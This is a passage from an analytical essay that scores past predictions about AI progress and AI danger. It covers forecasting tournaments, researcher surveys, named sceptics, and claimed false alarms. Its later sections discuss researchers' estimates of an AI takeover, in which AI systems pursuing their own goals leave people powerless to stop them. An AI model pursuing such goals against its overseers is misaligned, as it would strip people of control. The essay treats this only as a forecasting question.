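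Dreyfus complained that he had only described the programs of 1965 and had never said that computers couldn't play chess. He was right about the wording, since the sentence is in the present tense and was roughly true when he wrote it. But he had also argued that strong players see at a glance which part of the board matters instead of working through long lists of moves, and that a program that had to count out the alternatives would face too many to handle. Most readers would have concluded that a machine champion was very far off. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, won largely by counting out alternatives, at around 200 million positions a second.

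Dreyfus's wider argument held up much better than his remarks on chess. He thought AI researchers were wrong to assume that intelligence consists of applying explicit rules to explicit facts. He argued that people rely on skills and a sense of what matters in a situation, most of which they can't write down. The AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s depended on programmers writing it down, and they ran into roughly the trouble he had described. Common sense turned out to involve an endless supply of facts, and expert systems failed on cases their rules didn't cover. Terry Winograd, who had written one of the most admired language programs of the period, came to share much of Dreyfus's view.

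The chess game did little lasting damage to Dreyfus's reputation because chess was only one of his examples, and because the people who mocked him had made predictions that were further off. Neural networks are a bigger problem for his argument. They learn from examples instead of following written rules, which is consistent with his criticism of rules, but they have also acquired a good deal of what he called intuition without a body or a human life.

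Dreyfus did face consequences at the time. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, remembered being the only member of the AI community there who would be seen eating lunch with him. But the others were angry about the attack itself, and would probably have avoided Dreyfus even if he had won the game.

### What groups of forecasters expected

Forecasts from large groups are better evidence of what informed people believed than the predictions of one famous sceptic, who may just be stubborn or unlucky. Since 2021, most of these group forecasts have underestimated AI progress.

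In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. One benchmark was MATH, a collection of competition problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that the forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% by June 2022, and that many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. At the end of that month a Google model scored about 50%. Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for 2023, which were much more accurate. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, slightly lower than he expected, and the result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was at the 66th.

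The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was larger. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects of the questions and others superforecasters, meaning people with excellent records in contests like Tetlock's. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another to change their answers. The organisers have since scored the 38 questions with known outcomes, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI achieved:

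| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvements in language models produced all four of these results, so it is fairer to say that the superforecasters and the experts both made one large mistake about the pace of AI. The superforecasters made it more confidently. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, compared with about 1 in 500 for the experts' figures.

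The forecasters underestimated AI but expected too much of green technology. The domain experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable energy was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. Expecting little change is a good habit on most subjects, and it probably explains much of why people with excellent records elsewhere did so badly on AI.

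The tournament's record on AI is also weak evidence about who is right on the larger dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on the short-term questions and the risk of catastrophe they expected by 2100. The superforecasters' errors about benchmarks are therefore no particular reason to agree more, or less, with the people who fear AI most.

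Journalists judged the forecasters more harshly than their scores justify. The full headline of *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) includes the claim that they were all wrong. A forecaster who gave a 43.5% chance to a result that happened wasn't wrong in any useful sense, though one who gave 2.3% very nearly was.

### Researchers and the famous maths problems

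AI researchers have not been much better at predicting AI progress. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences several times since 2016, asking when AI would reach particular milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the first two rounds. Of the milestones he could judge from the 2016 round, the median researcher had predicted six too early and six too late. In the summer of 2022, a mostly new group answered the same questions. Nine milestones came earlier than this group expected and none came later. ChatGPT reached five of the nine three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

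Alexander suspects that many respondents didn't really calculate a date. They may have picked a number of years that sounded right for a hard or an easy problem, and given much the same number whatever year they were asked. He cites "Platt's law", a half-serious observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about thirty years away, which is soon enough to interest an audience but late enough that the forecaster will have retired.

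Forecasts about mathematics show how large the errors became. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and by 2022 the expected year was 2037. AI did it in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. One mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that they would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals.

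AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and reported the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. One question asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The respondents' median date was about 2054, thirty years after the survey, as Platt's law predicts.

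The actual wait was 21 months, ending on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations for fluid flow. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that the work may have taken as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars in computing. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026 AI had also solved 10 of the 49 open research problems that mathematicians had included in the FrontierMath benchmark as tests, five on its own and five together with people.

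The 2054 figure was badly wrong, but it may never have been a firm belief. In the 2016 survey, the researchers' median answer was 2061 when AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better than people, and 2138 when it asked when machines could do every occupation. If a small change of wording can move the answer by 77 years, most respondents had probably never thought hard about the date. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't, although the organisers took steps to limit this bias. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a response rate of 15% for the 2023 round.

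People who had more reason to think about the question did somewhat better. Between August and September 2025, the expert panel LEAP asked 277 experts for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives their median answers as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Some of the low answers reflected the prize rules more than doubts about AI. The rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many of the doubters thought this made the early dates almost impossible however capable AI was.

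Others were plainly sceptical about the technology. One expert on the panel quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. The Navier-Stokes solution came fifteen months later. The more hopeful panelists often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. The solution came about two months after that period ended, and from a different company.

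Enthusiasts also scored poorly on this question when they set too early a deadline. Taylor records that someone posting as Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one series of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.6² = 0.36. A sceptic who had said 2% would have scored 0.0004. If both had given the same probabilities for any AI model by the end of 2026, McLau would have scored 0.16 and the sceptic 0.96. Which of them scores better therefore depends on the deadline and on which models count.

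### Todd's scoring

In the widest recent comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts against what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Things they promised within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits that pattern if he meant Anthropic's own code.

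Todd says his own forecasts were wrong too. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on the main FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of 2027. He writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress continued on the new trend. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that looks stuck near zero may be about to climb quickly.

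Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July of that year.

Todd's comparison covers only one period, in which AI progress sped up. The same exercise in 1975 would have strongly favoured the sceptics. Todd also chose which forecasts to include, and he has argued for years that AGI may come soon. But he published his own predictions in advance, and they underestimated AI progress, which is awkward for his critics.

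Some forecasters got this period right. Epoch AI scored 421 people who had made predictions about 2025, mostly followers of a newsletter about AI, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They slightly overestimated the result on one programming benchmark (88% against an actual 80.9%) and underestimated it on a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% against 82%). Even this group underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by almost half. They also predicted that 2% of Americans would see technology as the country's biggest problem, when the real figure was about 0.6%.

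### LeCun, Marcus, Caplan and Zitron

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, described on Lex Fridman's podcast pushing a table with an object on it. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but LeCun believed that no text anywhere explains this. He said that however powerful a machine you trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", "it's never going to learn about this". By the end of the year, ChatGPT could correctly say that the object moves.

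This counts as a failed prediction because LeCun said "never" and described a test. His broader view is that a machine can't reach human-level intelligence from text alone and needs a model of the physical world. His example doesn't settle whether that is true, and the view has become hard to test because the leading models now also learn from images and video. In late 2025, LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company based on this view.

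Gary Marcus, who offered Musk the million-dollar bets, published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. Deep learning means training large neural networks. Marcus opened with Hinton's remark about radiologists as an example of the field's overconfidence, then argued that making the networks larger might stop working and that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". GPT-4 came out a year later and passed many professional exams that its predecessor had failed.

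Marcus's article is more careful than its title. He uses the word "perhaps", and many of his complaints are about reliability, since networks made things up and failed on unusual cases, as they still do. But people remember the title, and Marcus has stood by it. In November 2024, when the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark of hard math problems was about 2%, he declared in his newsletter that diminishing returns had been confirmed. Marcus can fairly reply that much of the improvement since then came from training models to reason at length and use other software, not from size alone. Even so, a reader who took "hitting a wall" to mean that progress was ending would have been badly misled.

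Marcus's comment on mathematics is harder to defend. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the kind of progress in mathematics that followed. According to Todd, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus does sometimes make predictions that can be clearly proved wrong. He has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI will manage at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000.

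The economist Bryan Caplan has already lost a bet that no AI would get an A on at least five out of six of his exams before the end of January 2029. He made the bet after giving ChatGPT one of his midterms in January 2023, on which it earned a D. Two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm, with what would have been one of the best marks in the class. Caplan had won all his earlier settled bets and said openly how surprised he was. He had made the easy mistake of assuming that the next few models would score about the same as the one he tested.

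Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter and hosts a podcast attacking the technology industry, mostly makes claims about business. Luu chose him for *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* because he was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had seen. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026, revenue was up from a year earlier by 30% at Meta, 23% at Google's parent company and 18% at Microsoft.

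Zitron set no date, so Luu concedes that someone could say Meta is dying but hasn't died yet. Luu's stronger criticism is of Zitron's reasoning, which relied on an outside estimate of Facebook's traffic even though Meta publishes its own user numbers. Those numbers showed no lasting fall, so the evidence did not support Zitron's conclusion even at the time.

### What the sceptics got right

Sceptics were right that AI would not be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Musk had thought it probably would be. Taylor judged his prediction mostly false, and added that it is hard to grade because AI was much better at some things than at others.

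Sceptics have also been right so far about the economy. By October 2026, Todd writes, AI had not had large effects on GDP or employment. Most forecasters expected this too, including Todd, who thought AGI might be close, so the sceptics deserve less credit than it may seem. But it does count against anyone who said that machines able to solve famous problems would immediately put masses of people out of work. Earlier predictions of rapid job losses in radiology had also been wrong.

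Sceptics often confused how capable AI was with how quickly organisations would change to use it. Someone who saw few workers losing their jobs in 2025 could easily conclude that the technology was weak. In 2026 it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and expect rapid change because the technology is strong. The Navier-Stokes solution is very weak evidence of how soon a hospital or a law firm will reorganise itself.

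### Does it cost less to predict too little?

The careers of these sceptics give no sign that their errors hurt them much, which might suggest that predicting too little is safer for a person's reputation than predicting too much. A Senate subcommittee invited Marcus to testify in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 appeared. Luu says people still cite Zitron as someone who has looked at the numbers, though this is an impression and not a count. The Forecasting Research Institute published its tournament results in 2025, and in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relied on the institute for expert forecasts of FrontierMath scores. The experts gave even odds that AI would score 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030, and AI passed both scores within months.

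But Simon, Minsky and Musk did not suffer much for their overpredictions either. If neither kind of error visibly harms famous people, we can't tell from their careers which kind does less harm. There are still some reasons to expect a difference.

Sceptics who say only that AI cannot do something yet are hard to prove wrong, because they set no date. *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence* stated that as of May 2023 no AI could reliably solve elementary word problems. Later progress cannot make that statement false, although a reader could easily have taken it as a forecast. The same is true of Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess. Sceptics who commit themselves can be proved wrong. LeCun said "never" and was wrong within a year, and Caplan named a date and was proved wrong almost six years before it. Enthusiasts who say "soon" are also hard to prove wrong,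 because the word is so vague.

Even when both sides name a date, the sceptic has a small advantage. Critics knew that Musk's forecast for 2025 would expire on 31 December, so they could have their articles ready. A sceptic's forecast of 2054 could be proved wrong on any day in the next thirty years, so critics can't prepare for a particular date.

Caution may also sound more responsible. When Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, many people accused him of falling for company hype, but his numbers turned out too low. Sceptics usually have no AI product to sell, so a wrong date may count only against their expertise, not their honesty. Luu had heard so often that everyone who takes AI seriously is a self-interested liar that he listed his investments before scoring Zitron. Sceptics can earn a living from scepticism too, however. Nor does caution sound responsible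 to every audience, and it did Dreyfus no good at MIT in the 1960s.

Researchers could test this by describing the same scientist to two groups of people, telling one group that her forecast was five years too early and the other that it was five years too late, and comparing how credible each group rates her. Nobody seems to have run this experiment for AI.

An advance that a forecaster failed to predict can be tied to a specific day. Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack on a particular day, and the Navier-Stokes announcement also has a date. The cases differ in whether anyone connected the day with the person who was wrong. Dreyfus's opponents made sure everyone knew the machine had beaten him. In September 2026, the news was that a machine had solved a famous problem, and hardly any of the 1,580 researchers behind the 2054 median had their names attached to that forecast.

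Predictions that AI would advance slowly may have hurt the people who believed them more than the people who made them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that companies and governments plan around forecasts that keep proving too slow, and so have less time to prepare than they think. This is plausible, though nobody has measured it. A student who started a doctorate in mathematics in the autumn of 2024, expecting the famous problems to stay out of AI's reach until 2054, would have been two years into it when the Navier-Stokes solution appeared. Hinton's advice could have kept a medical student out of radiology, but that student would at least have had time to change course.

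## AI warnings that critics call false alarms

A false alarm is a sincere warning of a harm that then does not happen. Critics of AI warnings also use the phrase for safety measures, forecasts whose deadlines are still years away, and statements they suspect are advertising. Showing that each of these was wrong requires different evidence.

| What critics call a false alarm | What would show that it was wrong |
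|---|---|
| A prediction of harm by a date that has passed | The harm did not happen, allowing for the stated probability |
| A precaution against a harm that someone judged possible | The harm was too unlikely or too small to justify the cost |
| A warning whose date has not come | Nothing yet, though its reasoning may already be poor |
| A warning that critics suspect of being publicity | The speaker did not believe it |

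Precautions are easy to misjudge because a sensible one will usually turn out to have been unnecessary. Suppose a company can spend $1 million on a delay that would prevent a $100 million loss. The delay is worth the money if the loss is more than 1% likely. If the likelihood is 5%, the company is clearly right to wait, but in 19 cases out of 20 nothing would have gone wrong without the delay, and a critic could say the company had panicked.

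### GPT-2 and the six-month pause

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company published only a small version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam. Newspapers wrote that the model was "too dangerous to release", and critics have quoted that phrase ever since. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

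OpenAI gave no date or probability for any harm, so it made no prediction that could fail. It withheld the full-sized GPT-2 for nine months as a precaution. Critics can fairly say this achieved little, since two computer science graduates published their own copy of the model in August 2019. GPT-2 was also too weak to do much damage. But people have since used better models for every purpose on OpenAI's list, so the company was right about the kind of harm, though it took a stronger model than GPT-2 to make that harm easy.

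The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 "for at least 6 months". In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) quotes the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" and points out that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed.

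The March 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" proposed a six-month pause, but signing it didn't mean predicting a disaster by September. No company paused, stronger models came out, and civilisation survived the next three years, so a pause wasn't needed to survive that long. That doesn't show whether six months of extra safety research would have been worth having, because the letter's supporters were mostly worried about later systems. Elon Musk's signature gave critics a better argument. He had registered his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023, so a pause at the leading companies would have helped him catch up.

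Other proposed precautions were too strict. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, suggested outside audits and tight security for models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, arguing that such models might threaten human existence if their goals went badly wrong. Meta had already released a model above that threshold for anyone to download, without serious harm. Supporters of a rule that treats a harmless, freely available model as a possible threat to humanity look like alarmists, even if they made no predictions.

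### Yudkowsky's early dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is probably the best-known person to argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He also made the clearest failed prediction of disaster in this debate. In 1999 he guessed that nanotechnology able to build things atom by atom would arrive "no later than 2010", and he wrote of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" on a scale that could destroy the planet. Nobody had such technology by the end of 2010.

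Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, collected this and other early claims in a 2022 essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He thought that many people concerned about AI gave Yudkowsky's opinions too much weight, and that Yudkowsky's record was a reason to give them less. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected his own small institute to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The whole range has now passed. Garfinkel also discussed a 2008 debate in which Yudkowsky argued that a single project might suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world without needing much computing power. That claim had no date, and Garfinkel treated it as a more disputable example, but so far several rival companies have advanced AI using enormous amounts of computing power.

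Only Yudkowsky's 1999 claim warned of harm by a particular date, and that warning was about nanotechnology, not AI. At the time, he saw superhuman AI as the way to save the world from nanotechnology, so his forecast of it for 2008 or 2010 was a hope. He was about 20 when he made the first claim, as Garfinkel acknowledged, and he later disowned much of what he had thought at that age. The early claims are therefore fair evidence about how far to trust his confidence, but weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

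Since then he has mostly refused to give dates. His 2023 article in *Time* magazine, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, contained none. This protects him from repeating his 2010 mistake, but it leaves readers with no deadline by which to judge him.

### The search for other failures

Critics often write as if there were many failed AI warnings. At a conference in December 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said there was "a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates", because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who calls the forecasts of "the doomer community" wrong "nearly without exception". The quoted passage gives no dates.

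That month, one AI safety advocate tested the accusation by asking Twitter users for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had failed. People cited GPT-2 and proposals for strict regulation. Some said that the protest group StopAI had once claimed on its website that any model above 10²³ operations might cause extinction, and had then deleted the claim. The advocate found this believable but couldn't confirm it. Nobody produced a prediction that met both criteria. The advocate also checked several published accusations of crying wolf, and none cited one either.

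The search was not systematic. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, most of the advocate's followers were sympathetic, and a prediction had to be very clear to count. But critics had a strong incentive to send in their best examples, so the result suggests that failed predictions of AI catastrophe are rarer than people like Mock imply. The advocate also wrote that if AI capable of overpowering humanity has not appeared by about 2035, it will be fair to say that the safety movement cried wolf.

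### Half of all entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Neither had happened after one year, and Todd found that AI had had no large effect on employment by October 2026. The five-year period ends in May 2030.

Some critics have already counted the warning as a failure. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) lists a "blue-collar bloodbath" among alarms that have not come true, but Amodei had warned about office workers, and Axios's headline said "white-collar". Jones also writes in the list that AI companies called "unimaginable risks" imminent, and links to a news report on a statement that hundreds of researchers and executives signed in May 2023. That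 statement calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" and gives no date.

Amodei's jobs warning will have failed if unemployment is still below 10% in May 2030 and employers are still hiring young office workers in about the same numbers as before. Even then, he could point out that he said only that the losses "could" happen. People will also argue about which jobs to include, because no official statistic counts "entry-level white-collar jobs".

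### Warnings whose dates have not come

In the autumn of 2026, several prominent researchers warned that much larger harms could come soon. Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback and now sits on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. He opened a public lecture in Toronto on 9 November by saying "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

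A week later, speaking as a private citizen on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he gave estimates for the coming year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he thought the risk of an AI takeover was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if companies raced ahead without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, explains that superintelligence here meant AI powerful enough to overthrow the government.

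Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research team on making AI systems behave as people intend, gave a longer deadline in September. He considers the risk from existing models low, but he wrote that AI could kill all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

| Warning | Date | If the event has not happened by then |
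|---|---|---|
| Christiano: about 10% for a takeover | November 2027 | Not a failure, since he gave this about 90% |
| Christiano: about 1 in 3 for superintelligence, unless the industry slows | November 2027 | Not a failure, since he gave this about 67% |
| Christiano: about 50% for a takeover at full speed | November 2029 | Moderate evidence that he was too worried, if nobody slowed down |
| Hubinger: more than 10% for human extinction | September 2036 | Not a failure if he meant a little over 10% |

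The last column can be made more exact by comparing each speaker with an imaginary sceptic who puts the risk of a takeover at 1% a year. The sceptic gives a 99% chance of no takeover by November 2027, and Christiano gives about 90%. A year without a takeover is therefore only 1.1 times as likely if the sceptic is right, which is almost no evidence. Over three years, the sceptic's figure is 0.99³, or 97%, and Christiano's is 50%. If companies continue at full speed and there is no takeover by November 2029, that outcome will be about twice as likely on the sceptic's view. A reader who started out undecided between the two should then favour the sceptic by two to one, which would be meaningful evidence against Christiano but wouldn't prove him wrong.

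His figures for different periods also imply something about how the risk grows. If the chance of a takeover is 10% in the first year and 50% over all three, then someone who has seen a quiet first year should expect a takeover in the next two with a probability of

1 − 0.5/0.9 ≈ 44%

That is about 25% a year, more than twice the figure for the first year. The rise is smaller at full speed, where Christiano put the first year's risk higher. He said that much of the danger lay further out. His forecast therefore gives no reason to expect him to be less worried after a quiet 2027.

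Hubinger's "more than 10%" is harder to test because it has no upper limit. Someone who privately thinks 11% and someone who thinks 60% could both have written it, and a decade without a catastrophe would embarrass only the second. Geoffrey Hinton's warnings are also hard to test, because a critic in the 2040s could choose either of two numbers. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to the subject, quotes him giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and also saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%.

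Bensinger and colleagues make a riskier prediction, that if anyone develops AI smarter than humans this decade, the result will be "an unprecedented catastrophe". They would clearly be wrong if a company built such an AI in 2028 and no catastrophe had followed several years later. They are less specific about when such an AI will arrive. They would not rule out the next year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away.

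A warning can be badly supported even if its predicted date is still far off. Ball complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he arrived at 10%, a figure that seems to Ball "plucked out of thin air". This is a better objection than saying that AI hasn't killed anyone yet, since Hubinger never said it would have by now. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, reports that Huang gave AI a "0% chance" of ending the world by 2030. Ball's objection also applies to that figure, which is just as exact and leaves no room for error.

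If Hubinger's extinction warning came true, nobody would be left to credit him. People can only ever look back on extinction warnings that did not come true, however good the forecasters were, so a long list of them is weak evidence about the next one.

An overstated headline can get a speaker blamed for a failed prediction they never made. The headline of Wells's article said that, according to a top researcher, AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano had given even odds of a takeover at full speed, and called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die if one happened. Together, these estimates put the chance of many deaths below 50%, and neither was about most people dying. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below 50%. If the world is intact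 in 2030, people will probably remember the headline rather than his estimates.

### The charge that warnings are advertising

Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone before 2030, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Within days, several writers argued that the claim was at least good marketing.

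Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and needed investors to believe in an extremely powerful product. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), uses the word "criti-hype", which the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Marx argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that predictions of disaster attract press coverage and impress investors.

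Some of these critics believe the warnings are sincere. Seymour and Ball don't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, also calls Coxon's fears heartfelt, but says that he belonged to an organised movement before he joined either company, and that the movement helped him get attention. If that is right, Coxon was campaigning rather than selling Anthropic's products, though campaigners also choose when to speak.

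Coxon's conduct doesn't look much like advertising. He criticised both companies by name, and according to the press reports that Goertzel summarises, he left two months before he would have received his shares. He also said that executives tone down their fears in public to sound sensible, which they would have little reason to do if fear sold the product. When Thomas Edison wanted to profit from fear in the 1880s, he aimed it at a rival's product, and his side publicly electrocuted animals with the alternating current his rival was selling. But as Jones suggests, frightening people about AI in general could also hurt a company's rivals, if it led to regulations that only the richest companies could afford to follow.

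Anthropic has used the danger of AI in its marketing at least once. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a July 2026 commercial about asking "hard questions" about AI. The company may have been promoting its own caution more than the danger, but the commercial makes it harder to insist that warnings and marketing never mix. The charge that warnings serve as marketing seems strongest for warnings about jobs. An employer who hears that AI could do half of all junior office work learns of a possible saving on wages, while a warning about extinction offers customers no such benefit.

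Marcus thinks even people who sincerely wanted to slow AI down gave AI companies free publicity by repeatedly saying AGI was close, and made them "far more powerful than they deserve to be". He believes they also helped convince the White House that language models were vital to the nation. He suggests this is partly why the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, fell out with Anthropic when it refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance and for drones that fire without human control. Marcus also fears people may stop listening to warnings before true AGI arrives.

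Warnings could plausibly have this effect even if they were accurate, but nobody has measured it. The companies were already telling investors that AGI was close, and they had products that people paid for. To measure how much the warnings added, we would need to know what investors would have done without them. Marcus's further claim that timelines of two or three years were hype has held up less well. Some of the failings he listed in 2025 as reasons for doubt concerned reasoning and scientific work, and AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics.

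### Has the accusation changed policy?

Opponents of AI regulation have used the argument that past warnings were false alarms. In August 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because no company's model had improved itself and left the others far behind. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of that sort, had placed those events in 2027, so Sacks was calling the warning false before its date. In December 2025 Donald Trump signed an order, which Sacks had promoted, to discourage states from passing their own AI laws. Its supporters mainly argued that fifty sets of rules would burden companies and help China, so Sacks probably could have got the order without mentioning false alarms.

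Sacks returned to the subject after Coxon's resignation, suggesting that it was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Huang called the AI leaders who talk of doomsday irresponsible and said "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Revell adds that Huang wanted governments to rely on existing laws instead of writing new ones for AI.

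Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups spread such accusations for their own reasons, and that the accusations influenced several politicians and the White House. He accepts that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings, and that any powerful interest deserves suspicion. If he is right about the politicians, the accusations have changed some minds, but that is still far from changing a law.

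Maxwell reports that the warnings Coxon and Hubinger posted led to calls for governments to take a larger role, including a call from Darren Jones, a former British minister, for an international treaty on superintelligent AI. The accusations did not shut Anthropic out of the White House. On 29 September, less than two weeks after Sacks's comments appeared, Amodei stood nearby while Trump briefed reporters after a meeting on AI.

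## Whether a false alarm weakens the next warning

Someone who fears AI may decide to keep quiet for now, expecting critics to hold an early mistake against them when the danger is closer. The argument for keeping quiet has four steps:

1. False alarms make people trust the warner less.
2. People who trust a warner less are less likely to act on the next warning.
3. The next warning will matter more than the early one, because the danger will be larger or more certain.
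4. People who see an early danger should therefore withhold the warning.

Researchers use the term "cry-wolf effect" for people's supposed tendency to respond less to a warning after earlier false alarms. The name is unfair to people who give sincere warnings, since the boy in Aesop's fable was lying. Forecasters worry about the effect. As Hurricane Sandy approached the American coast in 2012, the National Weather Service asked residents who thought the storm was over-hyped to be careful anyway, according to *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023).

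### What an alarm costs

A warning has a cost even when nothing happens. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that between 1996 and 2004 Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings, worth $2.7 billion. Leaving trust aside, a warning is worth giving when

p × L > C

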